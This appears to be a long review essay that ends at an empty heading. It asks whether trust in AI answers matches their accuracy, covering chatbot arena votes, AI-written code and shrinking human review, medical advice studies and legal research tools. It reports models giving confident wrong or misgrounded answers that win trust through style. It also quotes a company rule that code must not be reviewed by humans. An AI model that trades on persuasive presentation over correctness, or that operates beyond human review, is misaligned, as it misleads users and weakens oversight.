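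A statistical method called the *Bradley–Terry model* turns such votes into scores. It finds the ratings that best explain who beat whom, on the assumption that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. A lead of 100 points means that a model should win about 64% of its decisive votes, and a lead of 400 points about 91%. Correctness appears nowhere in the formula. If both answers are wrong, the more appealing one can still win and gain points.

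Accuracy affects the ratings only if voters notice it. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and another 80%, and their errors are independent. Only the better model is right in 18% of comparisons, and only the worse one in 8%. Suppose also that voters pick the right answer in 60% of these cases, about as well as people separated right from wrong answers in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, and choose at random when both models are right or both are wrong. The better model then wins 51% of votes, which gives it a lead of only 7 rating points even though it makes half as many errors. If voters picked the right answer 90% of the time, the lead would be 28 points. Voters probably do better than 60% on questions from their own work, and seeing two answers that disagree may also help them.

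Style can easily make this much difference. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 decisive votes from Compar:IA, a similar ranking run by the French government. They compared answers that differed by one standard deviation, a typical amount, on one feature, after allowing for the other features and for which model wrote the answer. More bold text went with 11.0% higher odds of winning, equivalent to a lead of about 18 points. More varied vocabulary went with 16.8% higher odds (about 27 points), and greater length with 8.3% higher odds (about 14 points).

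Adjusting the ratings for formatting alone moved Mistral's mistral-large-2512 from 3rd to 24th place and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. Adjusting for length and language as well moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. The ratings themselves changed less (the correlation between the original and fully adjusted ratings was 0.93), because a small change in rating can move a model many places when other models have similar ratings.

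Adjusting for length may remove some of the quality that voters noticed, because a longer answer may win by being more complete. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the adjusted and unadjusted rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted one measures ability better. They recommend publishing both side by side, which would at least show users which models' ranks depend most on presentation.

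Other papers also distinguish votes from accuracy. According to *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), rankings based on preferences favour answers that seem helpful but do little to ensure that those answers are true. *Search Arena* does not treat the preferred answer as the correct one, although experts in a small check agreed with 68% of users' decisive votes, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Votes seem more useful for comparing models than for judging whether any of them is good enough. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using only models that did not change. For the same pair of models, the share of votes rating both answers as bad rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that voters saw often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But in 2024, when most of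 the votes were cast, the stronger model in each pair kept winning the same share of the votes that picked a winner.

The same voters became harsher by 1.9 points a month, although the researchers identified voters by internet address, which several people can share. Newcomers in 2024 were also harsher from their first recorded vote than people who had arrived in 2023. Chen and colleagues think that better models raised people's standards for all models. The records don't include the models' answers, so the researchers cannot tell whether voters had learned to spot more errors or wanted more from a correct answer.

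Across all models on the site, including new ones, voters called both answers bad 19.4% of the time in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. A typical model on the site in August 2024 would have won about 78% of decisive votes against a typical one from May 2023.

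## Do programmers trust AI-written code as much as it deserves?

Programmers can check a model's answer by running it, which most chatbot users cannot do. If the code crashes or prints the wrong result, they find out within seconds. But running code reveals only the errors that affect the cases someone tries. A program can do its job and still let an attacker read its data, and nobody may notice until there is an attack. Code that is hard to understand may cause no trouble until somebody has to change it years later. So we should expect programmers to judge some kinds of error much better than others.

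### Early studies of wrong and insecure code

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) asked the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. They found at least one error in 52% of the answers. About 98% of the code examples had valid syntax, so the wrong ones usually looked like working code.

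Twelve programmers then compared some of ChatGPT's answers with human answers from the site. They failed to spot 39% of the wrong ChatGPT answers, especially when checking meant running code or reading long documentation. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. The 77% could overstate how much they trusted wrong answers, because people can prefer a flawed answer for its clear explanation, and because the figure depends on how many of the answers they saw were wrong. On average, they rated the human answers as more correct. All these percentages are rough because they come from only 56 pairs of answers.

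*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) studied errors that running the code does not reveal. Its 47 participants, mostly students, worked on five tasks in which a mistake could create a security flaw. An assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, was available to 33 of the participants.

| Task | Secure solutions with assistant | Secure solutions without |
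|---|---|---|
| Encrypting text | 21% | 43% |
| Signing a message | 3% | 21% |
| Restricting access to files | 12% | 29% |
| Adding a database entry | 36% | 50% |
| Formatting a number in C | 21% | 14% |

Across all the tasks, having the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure solution, after adjusting for experience and training. The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's summary suggests, because chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 6% of the time (p = 0.056).

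People with the assistant still rated their solutions as more secure, on average, in every task. Among those who wrote insecure encryption code, people with the assistant rated their agreement that it was secure at 3.5, and people without the assistant rated theirs at 2.0. One participant received message-signing code that failed to run because a line was missing. The participant worked out the problem from the error message and wrote tests, which passed, but then submitted an insecure solution.

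### Can programmers spot faults in newer assistants' code?

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 44 professional developers and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that used GPT-4o at the time. Each developer did one task with Copilot and another without it, knowing that the researchers would assess security. In the harder task, the program had to count the unread messages in a user's Gmail account. Copilot raised the share of developers who got this program working from 45% to 91%.

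None of the code was fully secure, with or without Copilot. The standard was strict, and leaving out a single recommended protection was enough to fail. Yet developers disagreed that their solution was secure after only eight of the 44 tasks done without Copilot and three of the 44 done with it. The experiment suggests that developers misjudge security with or without an assistant. It doesn't confirm that assistants make them more overconfident, because the difference between eight and three could easily be chance.

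When the researchers later told Copilot to review the code from the simpler task, it corrected 13 of the 14 cases in which the code might use an outdated security protocol and 42% of those in which the code failed to verify a server's name. Only two of the developers had deliberately raised security with Copilot.

Errors in logic can also be hard to see, even in a single line. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers on a language model's *assertions*, lines that check whether a result has some property and raise an error if it doesn't. In one example, a function reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. The model's assertion ignores pairs of equal numbers, so it can reject a correct result when the same number appears twice.

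The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, and their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both. If half the assertions were correct, the programmers would judge about 62% of them accurately, hardly better than the 60% for Palod and colleagues' high-school graduates on exam problems they could not solve. Explanations in plain English did not help the programmers overall, and poor ones made them more confident than no explanation did.

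The programmers worked in an online questionnaire rather than a programming environment, and the assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The programmers might have done better by running the code, although people in the experiment by Wen and colleagues approved many faulty programs that they could test. How well programmers judge assertions by reading them also matters because some researchers want developers to review assertions instead of the code itself.

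*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) found that 53% of scientists' accounts of writing code with AI mentioned running the code, 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person. The scientists' confidence in their checks did not reliably depend on which checks they had done. It was more closely related to how much they trusted the tool and how well they thought they could have managed without it. Someone who already trusts the tool may therefore feel sure after a weak check.

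### How much AI-written code do people review?

The best evidence about more recent models comes from workplaces. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of *pull requests* each developer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before merging it. The company came close to the goal after ten months. By then, it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

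Over the period, the share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

Workload explains this better than growing trust in AI-written code does, since the number of changes per reviewer doubled. After the goal was in place, people were about as likely to review AI-written changes as comparable changes without the label. They also left about 9% more comments on the AI-written ones and took about 20% longer to approve them. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a larger study of review conversations, by Zhong and colleagues, in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. Reviewers don't seem to be more lenient with AI-written code when they do review it.

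Quality at the company did not obviously drop with less review. The share of changes that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly, and AI-written changes were as likely to be merged as others. But bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all changes grew 1.8-fold, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes addressed old bugs or new ones. The share of reverts also doesn't reflect undiscovered flaws or code that is hard to maintain. Less human review may have been reasonable for errors that surface quickly, but the study doesn't show whether it was reasonable for errors that take longer to appear.

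These figures don't measure how accurate current coding models are, either. The company's developers had access to Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many programmers regarded as major advances, but a low revert rate doesn't show that the models made few errors. A single percentage couldn't fully describe accuracy, since the same code can pass its tests, contain a security flaw and be hard to maintain. Nobody appears to have compared programmers' confidence with the error rate of a coding model from 2026.

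Review varies much more in open-source projects, where anyone can propose a change. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests by AI agents in popular projects. It found that 61% had no recorded review, and 84% had no recorded review by a person. People may have read some of these changes without leaving a comment.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports more reassuring results for open-source AI research projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. Review rates were much lower among "fleet operators", falling from about 50% in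 early 2024 to below 30%.

People don't always accept code that no human has reviewed. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), maintainers merged 45% of agents' changes that only AI tools had reviewed, compared with 68% of those that only humans had reviewed. The maintainers may have ignored many changes they didn't want. But some companies deliberately forgo human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes StrongDM's instructions to its coding agents, which include the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

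### Why did trust fall while use rose?

In Stack Overflow's yearly survey of programmers, 44% of respondents used AI tools in their work in 2023, according to the company's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). The table shows later years, with trust figures for 2024 from The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* and The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025).

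| Survey | Use AI tools | View them favourably | Trust their accuracy | Distrust their accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 62% | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 2025 | 79% | 60% | 33% | 46% |
| 2026 | Question changed | 62% | Question changed | Question changed |

In 2026, respondents chose the statement that best described when they trusted AI output. Almost half (48%) trusted it when they could easily verify it, 7% trusted it for many tasks, including important work decisions, and 12% did not trust it for most tasks. Stack Overflow (2026) counts everyone who expressed any trust and reports a rise from 31% to 87% in a year. The 2025 and 2026 questions are too different for this comparison. Someone who trusts only output they can easily verify might well have answered "somewhat distrust" in 2025.

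A programmer can reasonably use a tool more while trusting it less. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, the assistant writes the code almost instantly, and checking it takes ten minutes. Trying the assistant first saves time on average if its code is right more than one time in six. A programmer who expects it to fail most of the time can therefore still save time by using it, as long as her check catches the failures. Some programmers also have little choice. He et al. note that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools.

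A change in who answered could explain much of the fall in trust. According to the response counts in Stack Overflow (2025), almost everyone who answered the 2025 question about using AI tools also answered the one about trusting them, including the 22% who did not use them. If none of those non-users trusted the tools, about 42% of users did, compared with 43% in 2024. So if the 2024 figure covered only users, trust among users may have barely fallen. But some non-users presumably trust AI, which would put the 2025 figure for users below 42%.

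The mix of visitors to Stack Overflow may have changed too. Our World in Data notes that people who use the site often are more likely to see its survey. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% said they visited less for simple questions. If people who are happy with AI answers stop visiting, the survey will overrepresent sceptics. Even a large shift in respondents' experience would explain only part of a ten-point fall, because in 2025, 37% of people learning to code trusted AI's accuracy, compared with 31% of developers with more than ten years' experience.

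The neutral option that Stack Overflow also says it added in 2025 can't explain why distrust rose by 15 points. Stack Overflow says the option shifted some answers, but the share of respondents who neither trusted nor distrusted AI was already 26% in 2024, and it fell to 22% in 2025.

Programmers may also have tried harder tasks as the tools improved. Among people learning to code, the share who thought AI handled complex tasks well fell from 41.5% in 2024 to 33.7% in 2025. Rising expectations could also explain this drop, as Chen and colleagues suggested for voters who compared chatbots. The surveys did not record how hard each person's tasks were, so they cannot separate the effect of harder tasks from that of rising expectations.

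Some of the fall in trust may reflect what programmers learned from using the tools. In 2025, 66% of respondents complained of AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", an impression they could have formed by running the code. In 2026, respondents mainly used AI to write code in areas they knew (67%) and to find bugs (61%), while only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. This pattern is sensible if they can check familiar code more easily. But the surveys did not measure how often the tools were right. If the tools became more accurate between 2024 and 2025, falling trust could equally mean that programmers were starting to underestimate them.

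## Do patients and doctors trust medical answers as much as they deserve?

Patients usually can't test a diagnosis the way programmers can test code, and if they wait to see whether a chatbot was right, they may find out too late. In experiments, lay people accept poor medical answers and also fail to use good ones. Doctors can compare a suggestion with their own knowledge and order tests, but they still sometimes follow bad advice and sometimes gain nothing from good advice.

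### Can lay people recognise a poor medical answer?

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients. They then had GPT-3, now a very old model, answer the same questions. Four doctors judged whether each of GPT-3's answers was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. The researchers used these judgments to class 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy.

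They then ran three experiments with 300 lay people, about 100 in each, and excluded a few of them. In the first, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and they were right about half the time, as expected by chance. In the second, 96 people rated ten answers each without knowing who had written them.

| Author of the answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
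|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

Participants judged 95% of GPT-3's better answers valid and 87% of its worse ones, which is equivalent to an AUC of 0.54. People scored a little higher on exam and trivia questions in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. The differences in willingness to follow the advice could easily be due to chance.

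However, a "low-accuracy" answer was not necessarily wrong, since that class included answers that got one "yes" and three "maybes". The four doctors also knew that GPT-3 had written the answers, which may have made them harsher. Three of them rated GPT-3's answers clearly lower than HealthTap's, while six other doctors who didn't know the source found no significant difference in accuracy. This isn't a clean test of bias, because the two groups were different people. But some of the "low-accuracy" answers would probably have passed a blind review, and accepting those was not much of a mistake for lay people.

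The comparison with doctors also favours GPT-3 because the HealthTap replies were often hurried. One, on how a football player should tape his fingers, contained several typing errors. Participants rated the doctors' replies 3.97 out of 5 for ease of understanding, against about 4.5 for GPT-3's. The experiment therefore does not show that people would prefer GPT-3 to a doctor who had time to explain.

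### The same advice under different labels

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, seem to have found the opposite. In two studies, 2,280 people read four short exchanges about stopping smoking, colonoscopy, acid reflux and agoraphobia (a fear of situations that are hard to escape). Everyone saw the same replies, which ChatGPT had drafted and a doctor had edited and checked. The researchers told each participant that the replies had been written by a doctor, by an AI, or by an AI with a doctor's help.

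People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic if they thought AI was involved, and in the second study they were less willing to follow it. The effects were small. In the first study, the AI label lowered reliability ratings by 0.28 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person who had read "doctor" would give a higher rating than one who had read "AI" about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. Labeling the advice as coming from both AI and a doctor lowered ratings by about as much, 0.29 standard deviations.

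The label had no clear effect on the only behavior measured, which was whether participants saved a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the advice. At the end of the second study, 19.3% of the doctor group and 18.5% of the AI group did so. Saving a link takes little effort, though, and is a much smaller commitment than taking a medicine.

Mentioning AI also lowers trust in the doctors who use it. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a doctor's trustworthiness at 3.88 when the description did not mention AI and at 3.61 to 3.66 when it did, even if the doctor used AI only for administration.

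The two sets of results are compatible because Shekar and colleagues hid the author and compared different texts, while Reis and colleagues kept the text the same and changed the stated author. People can like how an AI writes and still rate it lower for being an AI. The two effects are also similar in size. When the author was hidden, people trusted GPT-3's better answers about 0.4 standard deviations more than the doctors' answers, and its worse answers about 0.2 more. If we subtract 0.28 for the AI label, people who knew they were reading GPT-3 would trust its better answers slightly more than a HealthTap doctor's and its worse answers slightly less.

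This calculation is rough because Reis and colleagues averaged each person's ratings over four exchanges, which reduces the spread and makes the label's effect look larger by comparison. In the third experiment by Shekar and colleagues, which varied both the text and the label, labels had little effect overall. Participants trusted GPT-3's better answers more when they believed a doctor had written them, but not its worse answers. That difference may be chance, since there were only about 33 people for each label.

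It can be rational to trust advice less because an AI wrote it, if AI advice is less reliable on average. But a label that applies to good and bad answers alike can only lower trust in all of them, without helping people tell them apart. People seem to rely instead on whether the advice sounds right. In the experiment reported in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, participants found a nurse's advice more credible than an AI's, but whether the advice was intuitive mattered more. Judging advice this way protects people from errors that sound strange, but it also leads them to doubt correct advice that surprises them.

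### Where correct information gets lost

In these experiments, people judged finished answers to other people's questions. Real users have to describe their symptoms, and the answer depends on what they say. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) studied the whole process with 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024.

Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios, such as one in which a student suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. They then chose one of five responses, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had led to their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right response to each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (a model that searches the web). The control group used whatever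 they would normally use at home, and most of them used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant | Participant named one afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
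| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those of participants who had a model, which implies that at most about 48% of the control group named one. All four groups did about equally well at choosing a response. They were right 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and 56.3% for the models alone, and they tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

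The first problem was that users often gave the model too little information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message left out information needed to identify the condition, and in nine of those the user never mentioned any further symptoms. One participant with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

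Two other users described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain to GPT-4o in almost the same words, including a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model, but only the second user had said that the headache came on suddenly. The model's inconsistency and the missing detail probably both contributed, and a good doctor would have asked the first user how the headache started.

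The models made some of the errors themselves. In two conversations, the model started with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones after the user gave more details. In another, the model told a user in Britain to call an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

The second loss came after the conversation. In about half or more of the conversations where the model named a relevant condition, the participant did not name one in their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were on the list, so they did only slightly better than picking at random from the model's suggestions.

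Part of this is a failure of trust, since participants dropped correct suggestions and kept wrong ones. Trusting the models more would not have fixed that, because two-thirds of their suggestions were not on the doctors' list. It also could not have made up for symptoms that users never mentioned. Participants needed the model to ask about other symptoms, and then to say which of its two or three suggestions fitted best and why. Doctors routinely do both, because patients don't know which symptoms matter.

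The experiment also shows that a model's accuracy on complete written cases is the wrong standard for how much a patient should trust it. The models averaged 95% when given every relevant fact in tidy prose, but they named a relevant condition only 69% of the time in conversation with ordinary people. A user who based their trust in the chatbot on the 95% figure would be overtrusting it.

The chatbots did not appear to make people overconfident. Participants were more confident when they had chosen the right response, and those who used a model were no more confident than the control group. But GPT-4o users were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, even though they had done no better.

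People with real symptoms may describe them more fully than people who have read a paragraph about them. The models are also from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But testing newer models on simulated patients would not settle this. When GPT-4o played the patients, it named relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and it did well on different scenarios than they did.

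### How accurate are the models now, and what do the public think?

How accurate leading models are on medical questions in late 2026 depends heavily on the test. They do very well on exams. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* notes that advanced models match or exceed trained doctors on the certification exams for kidney specialists. But exam scores are a poor guide to what users get. In several cases, a model tested by Bean and colleagues answered more than 80% of exam questions about a condition correctly, while fewer than 20% of people using that model got the matching scenario right.

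Models do worse on longer, more open tasks. *MentalHospital* (2026) put 12 models through simulated psychiatric consultations. The strongest specialised medical model scored an average of 27 percentage points below medical trainees on five objective measures. But on subjective ratings, the best models scored higher than human experts for expressed empathy (2.16 against 1.22) and appropriate treatment (3.48 against 2.96). A patient who judged by manner could easily rank the models and humans in the wrong order. Google's health Overviews also scored poorly against physicians' criteria in September 2026. None of these results comes from the strongest general models of late 2026, which probably do better.

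Americans who use chatbots for health information generally do not say they trust them very much. Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, surveyed 5,111 adults for the Pew Research Center in October 2025. About 40% had ever got health information from a chatbot, and 22% did so at least sometimes. Of those who had ever done so, 18% called the information extremely or very accurate, 58% somewhat accurate, and 23% not too or not at all accurate. Among people who got information from doctors and other providers, 65% called it highly accurate, as did 48% of those who used major health websites and 7% of those who used social media.

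In June 2026, a second Pew survey asked 3,488 adults about eight reasons for using chatbots for health, and 34% gave at least one (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). Among these users, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and 5% unhelpful. The two surveys asked different questions, so 22% in one and 34% in the other do not show that use grew. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports growth over a year, with the biggest increases among first-time users and people aged 45 and over.

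A chatbot can help someone understand a lab result or prepare for an appointment without being highly accurate, so the contrast between 18% and 47% doesn't show that people rely on information they don't believe. It is more worrying that a quarter of American adults use chatbots to diagnose symptoms and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor, because participants in Bean and colleagues' experiment did no better, or did worse, on these two tasks with a chatbot than without one.

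These ratings can't be compared directly with the chatbots' accuracy, but the ranking of sources seems reasonable. In *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026), Pew found that Americans generally want humans to review what medical AI does. It also found that 47% expect AI to worsen relationships between patients and doctors, while 10% expect it to improve them.

### Doctors who gain little from a good model

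Human review helps only if doctors recognise when the model is right or wrong. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All the doctors could use their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4. Other doctors, who did not know which group each answer came from, graded the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

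The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a margin of error from −4 to 8. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%.

The trial did not measure why the doctors gained so little from GPT-4. They may have undertrusted it and might have done better by copying its answers, but there are other possible explanations. The researchers had refined their own instructions to GPT-4 over several attempts, while the doctors wrote theirs on the spot and may have received worse answers. The grading also gave points for listing supporting and opposing findings, which a model can do at length in seconds and a doctor with ten minutes per case may skip. And the 92% comes from only three attempts at six cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, says that the proposed explanations, including doctors dismissing correct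 suggestions that contradicted their first impression, remain untested.

Results from other trials are mixed. The same group ran a second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), on treating and managing patients rather than diagnosing them. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised the scores of the 92 doctors in that trial by 6.5 points, and they spent about two minutes longer on each case. But Medical Economics, a trade magazine, cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone.

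### Doctors who follow wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested for the opposite error, automation bias, which means relying too much on a machine's output. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each had 75 minutes for six cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of doctors in both groups chose to consult the recommendations, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

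Doctors who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed ones in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. If the groups did equally well on the three cases where both received sound advice, the second group's first-choice diagnosis was right in only about 62% of the other three.

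The trial shows that bad AI advice can still mislead trained doctors, but it had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. It also had no group without AI, so the 14-point difference combines two effects: some doctors may have abandoned a correct diagnosis, while others may have only missed the help that the control group received. Only the first is harm in the usual sense. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports an experiment with 223 health professionals that included a baseline, and wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below it.

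Doctors also seem to defer more to an AI's suggestion if they see it before forming their own judgement, according to a study described in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department.

One explanation for the results of Goh and colleagues and Qazi and colleagues is that doctors in both trials could not reliably tell when the model was right. This is simpler than supposing that American doctors trust AI too little and Pakistani doctors trust it too much. Suppose a doctor alone is right in 75% of cases and a model in 90%, and their errors are independent. A doctor who could always tell which of them was right would reach 97.5%. One who can't tell does best by always following the model, which gives 90%. But if half of the model's advice is wrong, as it was across the altered and sound cases of Qazi and colleagues combined,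 always following it gives 50%. The doctors in both trials could not have known in advance which of these situations they were in.

We also don't know how often either error happens in practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's support. A program trained to tell the two kinds of notes apart did little better than chance, and the researchers took this as evidence that doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's conclusions. But the notes would also look alike if doctors had ignored useful suggestions, so although the result is evidence against heavy reliance, it isn't evidence of good judgement.

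## Do people trust legal answers as much as they deserve?

Someone who follows bad legal advice may find out only when a deadline has passed or a judge has rejected the claim. Many people have no lawyer to ask first. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) reports that the number of people filing without a lawyer in American federal civil courts has risen more than 50% above earlier averages since ChatGPT's release, though the timing alone doesn't prove that chatbots caused it.

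### Advice from a model or a lawyer

The most direct evidence on lay people's trust comes from three experiments with 288 participants in *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024), a paper presented at the CHI conference in 2025. The researchers prepared 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law, inspired by real posts on Reddit. For each question, GPT-4o and a lawyer who specialised in the area each wrote a one-paragraph answer. In the first two experiments, participants read nine answers from each source and rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

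| Experiment | Participants | Told who wrote the advice | Model's advice | Lawyer's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | No | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| 1 | 50 | Yes | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| 2 | 78 | No | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People who did not know the source were more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyers', although the difference was only about half as large in the second experiment. When people knew the source, the difference nearly disappeared, mainly because they rated the lawyers' advice higher. Unlike readers of medical advice in the studies by Reis and colleagues, they did not rate the model's advice lower because it came from an AI. But the groups were small, and the evidence that knowing the source changed people's preference was weak.

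In the third experiment, 110 other people rated how sure they were that a model or a lawyer had written each answer. They could tell the two apart only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.59 (guessing would give 0.5). Even this weak ability makes it unlikely that people preferred the model's advice because they mistook it for a lawyer's.

The model's answers were shorter than the lawyers' (124 words on average, against 170) and harder to read. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may take complicated language as a sign of quality. The lawyers were also at a disadvantage because they worked unpaid and had to fit their advice into a paragraph, which lawyers rarely do for clients.

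Preferring the model's advice is a mistake only if that advice was worse, and Schneiders and colleagues did not check the accuracy of either source. The examples they print give some cause for concern. In one, GPT-4o and the lawyer described different offences, so at least one of them was wrong. The question was about a ticket issued under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o repeated that name and described the offence as obstructing the road. The lawyer presumed that the ticket referred to a different law, the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, and to breaking a traffic order for that particular road.

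In another example, a council had refused permission for a coloured metal fence. GPT-4o advised the homeowner to comply. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits needs no permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. If the lawyer was right, a homeowner who trusted the model could give up a fence they were entitled to build. A few examples can't show how often legal answers are wrong, though, so we need other evidence.

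### Real cases that do not support the answer

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) tested three commercial legal research tools on 202 questions about American law. The tools use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which they first search a legal database and then give the model the question along with the documents they find. LexisNexis had advertised its tool's linked citations as "100% hallucination-free".

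| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

An answer counted as incomplete if it was a refusal or cited nothing for its main claims. It counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or was *misgrounded*, meaning it was correct but cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated less often overall than GPT-4 working without documents. But the answers that Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI did give were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

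Many of the wrong answers cited real cases. According to Westlaw's tool, a court had found a ban on running a grocery store in a certain building potentially unenforceable, but the court had overturned a lower court's ruling to that effect. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state-owned land and cited the decision in which the state's supreme court struck it down.

Such mistakes are easy to make because a judge's opinion often sets out the lower court's ruling and both sides' arguments before the decision. A passage from the right case, on the right subject, can therefore state a view that the court rejected. Links in general search tools often fail to support the text too, but in law the reader also has to work out which court was speaking and whether a later decision overruled it. Someone who checks only that the case exists may trust the false answer more after finding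 it.

Westlaw's tool also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after writing the answer and omits those to overruled cases. If so, users get no citation for the claims they most need to check.

### How accurate are newer models?

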